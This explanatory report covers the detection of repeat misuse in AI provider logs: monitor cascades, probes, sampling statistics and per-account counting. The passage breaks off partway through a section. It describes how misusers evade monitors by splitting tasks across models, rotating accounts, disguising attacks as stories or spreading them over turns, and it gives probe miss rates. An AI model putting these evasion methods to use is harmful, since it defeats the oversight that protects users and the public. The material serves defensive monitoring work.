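# Detecting repeated prohibited actions by users or agents in large AI deployment logs

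## Why repeat offenders are hard to find in AI logs

Companies that offer AI systems prohibit some uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and keep logs partly to enforce these rules. A log records what users and agents sent to a system, what it returned and which tools it used. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web. Detecting repeat offenders means using the log to identify the few people, groups or agents who repeatedly break the rules.

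Repeat offenders are hard to find mostly because they are a small share of a very large number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. No staff could read what that many people write, so software does most of the reading, and it misses some offenders and flags some innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, that would be 1.2 million people a week.

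### What a log holds and what it lacks

A useful log entry records the account that made the request, the time, the text of the request and response, any tool calls (an agent's commands to search, run code or edit a file) and the scores from a monitor. A monitor is a classifier or language model that scores activity for signs of a violation. When a score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag to mark the activity as needing attention, though the flag may be wrong. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps similar logs for abuse monitoring, which may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI creates these logs by default for use of its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls its models. It keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the law requires longer or it reasonably needs them for longer to protect its services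 or other people.

Repeat offenders are hard to find in logs that are kept for only 30 days. If someone breaks a rule once a month on average, at random times, the log will contain two or more of their violations on only about 26% of days. A provider can keep a running count per account after it deletes the text, but reviewers then can't check whether the earlier flags were right.

Consumer products have different retention rules. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI schedules a deleted ChatGPT conversation for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the conversation or must keep it for legal or security reasons. Google may keep Gemini chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them.

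The larger gaps come from business customers. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, an approved customer's prompts and responses stay out of the abuse-monitoring logs, except for images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material. The safety checks that run on this traffic judge each interaction alone, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A provider might still count the alerts these checks produce, but the checks cannot use the text of earlier requests to interpret a new one. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in the customer's own storage or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but does not see the text.

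Anthropic was stricter at first. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company, from 9 June 2026, to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform offering its "Mythos-class" models, the most capable ones it sells. In September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the company announced a system that leaves the data in cloud storage the customer controls, and gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models until the system was ready. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported an early release of the system in November 2026. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but they hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data and alerts both parties, but only the customer can read the transcript behind the alert.

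These arrangements let a provider search for patterns in text that its staff never see. They also leave the customer to check any flags, which works if a thief is using the customer's credentials but works much less well if the customer is the offender.

A provider's log does not show what an actor does elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, asks a strong commercial model those questions, and uses a weaker model on his own machine to assemble the answers. The commercial provider's log contains the questions but does not show that they are part of a harmful task.

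### Violations, sessions, accounts and actors

A violation is an action that a careful reviewer would judge to be prohibited by the provider's rules. A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, and a transcript is its full text, including tool calls. An account is the identifier under which a provider records activity. An actor is the person, group or agent responsible for the activity, and may have several accounts. Providers want to stop actors, but their logs identify only accounts.

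Suppose a man asks for help writing ransomware on Monday, gets a refusal, and rephrases the request four times in the same session. On Thursday he opens a new account and asks again. Whether he has repeated the violation depends on whether the analyst counts by request, session or account.

| Unit of counting | Count | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on each account | 5 on the old account, 1 on the new | Yes, on the old account |
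| Sessions with a violation on each account | 1 and 1 | No |
| Sessions with a violation by the actor | 2 | Yes |

A user might repeat a prohibited request for ten minutes, then return later on a different account and try again. Counting requests would flag him as a repeat offender, but it would also have flagged him if he had never come back. Counting sessions on each account would miss him because each account has only one. Counting sessions per actor would correctly identify him, but logs don't directly show which accounts belong to the same actor.

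Shared accounts can make several one-time offenders look like one repeat offender. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's API may send thousands of users' requests through one account, so twenty violations there could come from twenty different people. Stolen accounts are worse, because the name on the account belongs to the victim. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in the months before September 2026 involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, and that such cases are hard to detect without being able to monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

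A campaign is misuse with a single aim, spread over several sessions or accounts. Sometimes no single session in a campaign contains anything a reviewer would object to. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step, requesting a cover letter in one query and answers to interview questions in another. A monitor that scores one transcript at a time has little evidence of such misuse, as Brown and colleagues found when they split hacking tasks over many accounts.

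### The base-rate problem

Four quantities describe how well a method finds offenders.

- The base rate is the true share of offenders among all accounts, or of violations among all sessions.
- Recall is the share of true offenders or violations that the method finds.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or sessions that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

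When offenders are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the test has a low false positive rate. Suppose 100 of 10 million accounts belong to repeat offenders, a base rate of one in 100,000. A test with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the offenders, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent accounts. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 0.9%.

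In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because the base rate *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, and precision reaches 50% only when the false positive rate *f* falls to about *b* × *r*, which is about as small as the base rate. The figures below are for the 10 million accounts, with recall fixed at 90%.

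| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A test that caught all 100 offenders at the 0.1% false positive rate would still have a precision of 1%.

Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site whose machines write a million audit records a day, with two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If the software flags every intrusion record and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it flags only 70% of intrusion records,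 the figure is still 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are genuine, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test by its accuracy and ignoring how rare the thing it detects is.

He also doubted that 50% would be good enough. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false, though he knew of no such experiment on security staff.

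Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged accounts. If it sends them to a second, more careful reviewer, that reviewer must read about 112 accounts for each offender found, which is a lot of work but may be justified for the most serious violations. Closing flagged accounts automatically would cut off access for 10,000 innocent people.

A negative result is not reassuring either. In the same example, an unflagged account is innocent with a probability above 99.999%, almost entirely because nearly all accounts are innocent. A test that flagged nobody would classify 99.999% of accounts correctly but catch no offenders, giving it a recall of zero.

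Precision measured in an experiment also tends not to hold in live traffic. Brown and colleagues (2026) mixed attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many benign ones, and they say in their abstract that their monitor's advantage narrows as the benign background grows very large. With 100 innocents per offender, the test from the example (90% recall, 0.1% false positive rate) would have a precision of 90%, compared with 0.9% in the population of 10 million, where offenders are much rarer. A provider working on live logs also does not know its base rate and has to estimate it.

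### Why repetition helps, and when it does not

Axelsson's calculations assume that an intrusion affects a single event in the log. He acknowledged that this assumption is weaker for methods that look for a stolen identity, because the intruder may keep acting under someone else's name. A repeat offender by definition leaves more than one trace, which is the provider's main advantage.

Suppose that the provider acts only on accounts that the test flags on two separate occasions, with the same error rates each time and independent errors. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the provider misses nine more offenders than it would with one flag. The false positive rate falls much further, to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The provider now acts on 81 offenders and about 10 innocent accounts, a precision of 89%. Each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by recall divided by the false positive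 rate, here 900. The first flag raises the odds from 1:100,000 to about 1:111, and the second raises them to about 8:1.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, addresses the same problem: acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals instead. The arithmetic above shows how many flags should be enough, and over what period, only if two conditions hold.

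Repeated flags improve precision this much only if they are independent. Innocent people often have an ongoing reason to trip a monitor, such as a security analyst whose job is to take malware apart. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent accounts in the example belong to people like that, and that the test flags them every time. Requiring two flags then leaves 81 offenders among about 1,090 accounts, a precision of 7% instead of the 89% calculated by assuming independence. Requiring a third flag lowers precision slightly, because it loses another eight offenders and hardly any innocent accounts. The provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as a person's review of the transcripts.

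Heavy use also makes repeat offenders harder to find, because innocent accounts accumulate false flags. Brown and colleagues report that their standard monitor caught essentially all attacks contained in one context at a false positive rate of 5% per session. At that rate, an innocent account with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one flag if errors were independent. Two flags are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse on an account with three sessions than on one with three thousand.

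The provider must also attribute the evidence to the right actor. If someone uses a new account for each violation, no account gets a second flag, so a rule that requires two flags will miss them however good the monitor is. Brown and colleagues proposed a defence in 2025 that accumulates evidence over a user's past queries. It depends on a stable account or identifier, and they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to evade it. When several people share an account, or someone steals it, flags accumulate against a person who did not commit the violations.

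A provider therefore usually starts by scoring sessions with a monitor, then samples some for closer reading, counts each account's violations and decides how high a count justifies action. Next it links the accounts and sessions that seem to belong to one actor, which often means correcting the counts. Finally, people review the cases and hear appeals from account holders.

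## Choosing which logs to read: scoring and sampling

Running a capable language model on every session in a log is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring everything with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. A cascade is less expensive. A cheap check scores all the traffic, a language model judges what the check escalates, and people read what the model passes on. That is often still too much to read, and the cheap check misses some violations, so providers also need to sample.

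### Cascades and what they cost

A cascade saves money by running the expensive step rarely. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per session, the language model costs *c*₂, and the check escalates a share *e* of sessions, the average cost per session is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the monitors that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first cascade ran a small language model on every exchange (a prompt and its response) and sent about 10% of exchanges to a model that cost three times as much to run. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on every exchange, so the way to save more was to find a cheaper first check.

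Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small language model with a linear probe. While a language model writes a response, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen so that harmful exchanges score high. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

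In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's scores then determines whether the exchange is flagged. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A "serious hole" is a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

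| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Live queries flagged | Serious holes found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One language model on every exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

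The cascade with the probe used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade but flagged somewhat more queries. The testers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference between the two cascades in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged in a month of live traffic ending on 1 January 2026. It counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged users were innocent, but it does mean that the false positive rate per query was at most about 0.05%. The testing shows how hard the system is for skilled attackers to beat, but it doesn't measure recall on live traffic, which is the share of ordinary violations the system catches.

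A cascade misses any violation that its first check doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 95% of violations and the language model recognises 90% of those, the cascade finds 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). Providers therefore set the first threshold low, since a mistaken escalation uses only a little computing, whereas a mistaken flag denies a user an answer or takes up a reviewer's time. The two steps should also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, and that the probe and language model worked better together than two language models.

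### Error rates depend on who is asking

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and tested the probes on several kinds of request. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced language model, used as a judge.

| Request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding request | Flagged by mistake | 0.7% | 0.3% |
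| Innocent security question | Flagged by mistake | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Innocent security conversation over several turns | Flagged by mistake | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack request | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack hidden in a very long prompt | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack built up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack disguised as a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe flags innocent security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, a difference that an overall false positive rate would hide. If its errors were independent, someone who asked 20 innocent security questions would have a 75% chance of at least one flag, compared with 13% for someone who made 20 ordinary requests. A provider that ranks accounts by number of flags will put many security professionals near the top.

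Repeated attempts also make an offender more likely to be caught at least once. The probe misses 42.5% of attacks disguised as stories, but if the misses were independent, it would miss five such attacks in a row only about 1.4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

Checks that use little compute can also fail on types of traffic that nobody tested them on. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduced the miss rate to 3%. This matters for agents because their transcripts can be very long.

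Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags prompts that score above the upper one. The language model classifies only the prompts in between, where the probe's score is inconclusive. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, and Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error are wide, and the results come from test sets, not live traffic. The error is a weighted average in which a mistaken flag on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A provider more worried about missed attacks would choose different thresholds.

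At Anthropic's rates, a provider with 100 million exchanges a day would send 5.5 million to the language model and get 50,000 flags. If a reviewer can read 100 exchanges a day, the provider would need 500 reviewers to read them all, for only one category of misuse, so most providers will end up reading a sample.

### How often a random sample catches the same person twice

A random sample of the log can reveal violations that every monitor missed, but it is much worse at showing that a particular user or agent is a repeat offender.

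Suppose that an actor commits *k* violations, each in its own session, and that reviewers read each session with probability *q*. The chance that they see at least *m* of the violations is a binomial tail:

P(at least *m*) = the sum, for *j* from *m* to *k*, of C(*k*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* sessions out of *k*. Take an actor with 50 violations and a provider that reads 1% of sessions. The chance of seeing none is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is 39.5%. The chance of seeing exactly one is 30.6%, which leaves only 8.9% for two or more.

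| Violations | Reading 1%: one or more seen | Reading 1%: two or more seen | Reading 10%: one or more seen | Reading 10%: two or more seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 41.0% | 8.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 80.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise 80% of them, the effective sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the chance of catching the actor with 50 violations falls to 33%.

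At a 1% sampling rate, an offender commits 100 violations on average before reviewers see one. If the provider relies on the same sampling to find a second, the offender commits another 100 on average.

The provider should pull and read an account's whole history after the first confirmed violation, without waiting for a second to appear in the sample. This raises the chance of exposing the actor with 50 violations as a repeat offender from 8.9% to 39.5%, because the sample has to include only one of the violations. The extra reading is usually modest. If a sample of 100,000 sessions contains violations from 200 accounts with 100 sessions each, pulling their histories adds about 20,000 transcripts. The provider can also count each account's violations directly instead of estimating how many the sample missed.

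Pulling a user's history after a first hit reaches only as far back as the log does, and it exposes everything that person wrote. If the first hit is a mistake, reviewers end up reading an innocent user's private conversations, which is a good reason to have a second reviewer confirm the hit before anyone opens the rest. Pulling the history also doesn't reduce the 60.5% chance of never seeing the offender.

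### Uniform, by account or by score

Choosing the sessions differently can reduce the 60.5% without more reading. In this example, a log has 10 million sessions from 1 million accounts, and reviewers can read about 100,000 sessions. One offender has 50 violations in 100 sessions. A second has two sessions, both violations, perhaps because he opens new accounts often. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one violation by each of them.

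| How the provider samples | 50 violations in 100 sessions | 2 violations in 2 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all sessions | 39.5% | 2.0% |
| Every session from 1% of accounts | 1% | 1% |
| One session from each of 10% of accounts | 5% | 10% |
| By monitor score, with violations at 10 times the usual rate | 99.5% | 19% |
| By monitor score, with violations at a tenth of the usual rate | 4.9% | 0.2% |

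Uniform sampling of sessions is more likely to select heavy users because they have more sessions. Reading whole accounts is a poor way to find offenders, but it shows everything each selected account did, so it is the natural way to estimate what share of accounts offend repeatedly. Sampling one session per account gives small accounts a better chance of being selected, which helps find people who spread their activity across many accounts.

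Sampling by monitor score is by far the best method if the monitor is any good. But if an offender has learned to make his requests look harmless to the monitor, he is less likely to be sampled than he would be under random sampling, as the last row shows. Using the monitor's scores both in the cascade and to draw the sample makes this worse, because both steps then miss the same requests.

A sensible compromise is to read mostly high-scoring sessions but reserve a fixed share of the reading for randomly chosen ones. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommends oversampling categories that are rare but important, such as mental health crises in a set of conversations where they make up only 5%. It also recommends reviewing cases that the monitor did not flag, because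 this is the only way to find what it misses. Unusual behaviour can also guide the sample, as a later section explains.

### Correcting for an uneven sample

A sample that favours suspicious sessions will contain a much higher proportion of violations than the full log. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each sampled violation as 1/π violations, where π is the probability that its session was sampled. For example, a violation from a session sampled with probability 1% counts as 100. Over many possible samples, each violation in the log contributes π × 1/π = 1 on average, so the estimated total is also correct on average.

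This holds whether the monitor's scores are good or bad, as long as every session has some chance of being selected. If the provider never samples low-scoring sessions, it cannot learn what they contain by weighting the sessions it does sample.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used this method every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates prevalence, meaning the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule. The system gives each item a sampling weight:

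weight = views × (monitor score + a small constant)

The constant keeps every item in play, including those that the monitor considers harmless. The system draws a sample each day, with typical sizes between 10,000 and 100,000 items depending on the rule, and a language model labels each one. Dividing by the sampling probabilities then gives

prevalence = weighted views of violating items / weighted views of all items

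For the three rules Dobi and colleagues report on, the samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Labels from the language model cost about 95% less than labels from people, and Pinterest went from measuring monthly or quarterly to daily. Before using a new measurement, staff compare the model's results with the majority vote of three human labels and proceed only if the difference is within a set tolerance. Afterwards, they keep sending a random part of the sample to human reviewers to check whether the model's labels have drifted. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations are.

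Weighting the sample too heavily by score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with the same number of labels, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring it, and weighting by the score squared narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Weighting by the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny sampling probabilities dominated the estimate. A bad monitor does less harm than such extreme weighting. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the margin widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

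Inverse-probability weighting doesn't correct mistakes in the labels, and with rare violations these can swamp everything else. If the true prevalence is θ, and the labeller has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the measured prevalence is

measured θ = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, almost double the truth. This is the base-rate problem again. A provider that knows *r* and *f* can solve for the true value:

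θ = (measured θ − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In this example, the correction removes the bias and recovers the prevalence of 0.1%. But the provider also has to estimate *f* from a sample, which leaves the result very uncertain. If it checks 10,000 innocent items and finds 10 false positives, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%, so the corrected prevalence could range from about 0.03% to 0.17%.

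An AI provider could use the same design with sessions in place of items. The main difference is that its labeller would read private conversations.

### Why the estimate can't judge one account

It is tempting to apply these weights to a single account, but the results can be absurd. Suppose that reviewers find two violations on an account, one in a session drawn with probability 0.5 and the other in a session drawn with probability 0.02. The estimated number of violations is

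1/0.5 + 1/0.02 = 2 + 50 = 52

Reviewers have seen two violations, and the account may well have only those two. If it does, and the draws are independent, these are the possible outcomes:

| Violations in the sample | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | 0 |
| Only the one drawn with probability 0.5 | 49% | 2 |
| Only the one drawn with probability 0.02 | 1% | 50 |
| Both | 1% | 52 |

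These estimates average exactly 2, the correct number. Across a million accounts, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the provider gets a good estimate of the total. Errors don't cancel out for a single account. One user in 50 with this history would appear to have committed at least 50 violations.

The large estimates also come from the sessions the monitor scored as least suspicious, because a low score gives a session a small sampling probability and therefore a large weight. If a reviewer wrongly labels one such session a violation, an innocent person appears to have committed 50 violations.

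The weighted estimate helps answer questions about the whole log, such as whether violations rose after a new model came out. For a decision about one person, the provider should pull that person's history and count the violations. Pinterest keeps the two uses separate and never acts against users or content based on labels from its prevalence system.

### What finding nothing proves

Many samples will contain no violations at all. That does say something about the log, but less than people tend to assume.

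If a share *p* of transcripts contain violations and the reader has recall *r*, then *n* independent transcripts will yield no findings with probability (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, the provider needs that probability to be below 5%, which takes about 3 / (*p* × *r*) transcripts when *p* is small.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan a search for faults in tests of AI agents. They calculated that they would need about 75 transcripts graded by people (assuming 80% recall), or about 120 graded by an AI scanner (assuming 50% recall), to conclude that fewer than 5% of a test's transcripts showed a given fault. The same formula gives the sample sizes needed for rarer violations.

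| Rate to rule out | Transcripts needed at 80% recall | Transcripts needed at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | about 3,700 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 374,000 | about 599,000 |

An upper bound of 5% is reasonable when checking for a faulty test, but it is too loose to be much help in detecting misuse. If a reviewer finds no violations in 120 transcripts from a log of 10 million sessions, the log could still contain almost 500,000.

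The plan assumes that someone checks every finding and removes the false ones, which is reasonable if there are few findings. It also assumes that the scanner catches half the faults. Mohl and colleagues meant this to be conservative, but their scanners' measured recall ranged from 17% to 93%. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only ten confirmed faults. At that recall, ruling out a 5% fault rate would take about 350 transcripts instead of 120.

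Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a provider's log, because sessions from the same account resemble each other. If 120 transcripts come from 12 users, they are closer to 12 observations than to 120, and the provider has learned little about other users.

Nor does a low rate across the log clear any particular account, as the binomial calculation showed.

Measuring a monitor's recall is even harder because it requires a set of known violations. Mohl and colleagues say a useful estimate needs about 100. To find that many, people must read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a violation, but about 10 million if only one in 100,000 does.

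To save effort, the researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test and then applied inverse-probability weights. They still had trouble reaching 100 confirmed faults. The weights also make the result sensitive to chance, because each miss found among the unflagged transcripts stands for many others. If a provider reads 1,000 of 10 million unflagged sessions and finds one violation, its best estimate is that the monitor missed 10,000, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 56,000. Audits of unflagged accounts, covered in a later section, have the same problem.

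### Extrapolating from a small sample

A count of zero violations doesn't reflect that some harmless transcripts came much closer to a violation than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those near misses to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. The paper covers what a model does, such as whether it will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, but not how many users ask.

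A model's responses vary, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on another attempt. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given request produces the prohibited output on one attempt. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test, either by running the request many times or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful output.
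2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the extremes follow a common statistical pattern, the Gumbel distribution, the points fall close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score expected for the worst request in a much larger set.

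Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

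If none of 900 requests succeeds, a count of violations shows only that the success rate is probably below about 0.3%. The elicitation probabilities also show whether a few of those requests came close to working or none did. The difference matters when people keep trying, because a request with a 0.1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A provider that logs only successful violations would miss the hundreds of refusals that came before a success.

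A factor of ten is a large error, and conditions in a live service are less favourable than in these experiments. The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test requests to a billion live ones covers six. The test requests and the later requests also came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, which Jones and colleagues did not test. Finally, the line is fitted to ten points, so a different set of test requests can shift the forecast noticeably.

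Extrapolation is least reliable when the offenders are a separate group from everyone in the sample. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a repeat offender, a random sample of 1,000 accounts will probably contain none of them. A provider could still extrapolate from the sample's monitor scores, but it would be predicting the scores of innocent users who look unusually suspicious.

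## Counting violations per account, exactly and approximately

A sample shows how common violations are across a log, but a provider needs a count for each account to act against individual accounts. The simplest count is the number of times the monitor has flagged an account, although some flags will be false.

Computer scientists have worked for more than forty years on counting events in large streams with little memory. Many of their methods use a sketch, a small data structure that estimates counts without storing one counter per item. The estimates can be wrong, so a provider should first check whether it needs them, and it usually doesn't when counting flags per account.

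### When exact counts fit in memory

A 4-byte counter for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 4.8 GB in total, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The identifiers can take more space than the counters. *Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams* describes an advertising broker with 120 million monthly visitors, whose identifiers are 128 to 512 bits long and take up 2 to 8 GB. At 128 bits each, identifiers for 1.2 billion users would take about 19 GB, which still fits in a single server's memory.

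The provider only needs to store counts for accounts that have been flagged, and most never are. If a monitor raises 10 million flags in a month, at most 10 million accounts need a counter. Storing a 16-byte identifier and a 4-byte counter for each takes 200 MB, or perhaps 400 MB with the spare room that a lookup table needs. If several servers share the work, each can handle a fixed set of accounts, so all the flags on one account reach the same server.

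Sketches are most useful when there are far more items to count than accounts. A provider might want a count for every combination of account, behaviour and target, such as how often one account has probed one company's login page. It might also count network addresses, or prompt templates, which are prompts with the variable parts removed. If a log contains 10 billion distinct combinations, an exact table with 20 bytes per entry takes at least 200 GB. Sketches also help when many data centres must combine their counts without sending every event to one place.

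No AI provider appears to have published an account of using sketches on its logs. The methods come from databases, advertising and network monitoring, so the figures for flags here are calculated rather than measured on a live service.

### Misra–Gries and Space-Saving

A heavy hitter is an item that accounts for more than a set share of a stream. If the stream has *n* events and the share is 1/*k*, there can be at most *k* − 1 heavy hitters. Misra and Gries (1982), in *Finding Repeated Elements*, showed how to catch them all with only *k* − 1 counters. Applied to flags, the method works as follows:

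1. If the flagged account already has a counter, add one to it.
2. If it has none and a counter is free, give it that counter and set it to one.
3. If every counter is in use, subtract one from each, free any that reach zero, and discard the new flag.

The Space-Saving algorithm (Metwally et al.) changes only the third step. It reassigns the smallest counter to the new account, adds one to it, and records the counter's old value as the possible error, because those earlier flags may belong to other accounts.

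The table shows the results of running both methods with two counters on ten flags. Account A has five of the flags, B has two, and C, D and E have one each. The possible error is in brackets.

| Flag on | Misra–Gries | Space-Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 1 | A 1 |
| B | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| A | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| C | A 1 | A 2, C 2 (1) |
| A | A 2 | A 3, C 2 (1) |
| D | A 2, D 1 | A 3, D 3 (2) |
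| A | A 3, D 1 | A 4, D 3 (2) |
| B | A 2 | A 4, B 4 (3) |
| A | A 3 | A 5, B 4 (3) |
| E | A 3, E 1 | A 5, E 5 (4) |

Misra–Gries never overcounts. Each time it reaches the third step, it removes *k* flags on *k* different accounts: the new flag and one from each counter. That can happen at most *n*/*k* times, and each time costs an account at most one flag. The lecture notes in University of Utah's *Heavy Hitters* state the resulting bound:

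true count − *n*/*k* ≤ estimate ≤ true count

An account with more than *n*/*k* flags therefore always keeps a counter. In the example, the third step happens twice, so A's counter ends at 3 instead of 5. B is no longer on the list despite having two flags, while E is still there with one.

Space-Saving never undercounts an account on its list. With *m* counters, the counts always add up to *n*, so the smallest is at most *n*/*m*, and no count can be too high by more than that. In the example, E and A both end with a count of 5, though E has only one flag. E's recorded error of 4 means that its true count could be as low as 1, whereas A's count has no error. A provider that looked only at the totals would treat E, an innocent user, the same as A, the worst offender.

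*An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private* (Holland, 2025) reports that Space-Saving is almost always the more accurate of the two in practice. Metwally and colleagues explain that it does best on skewed data, where a few items account for most of the events and their counters grow much larger than the rest. Flags may not be that skewed. If most of them are one-off mistakes on innocent accounts, new accounts will keep replacing the ones with small counters.

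The number of counters needed depends on how many flags an account must have before the provider insists on catching it. The table gives the figures for Misra–Gries with 10 million flags and 20 bytes per counter.

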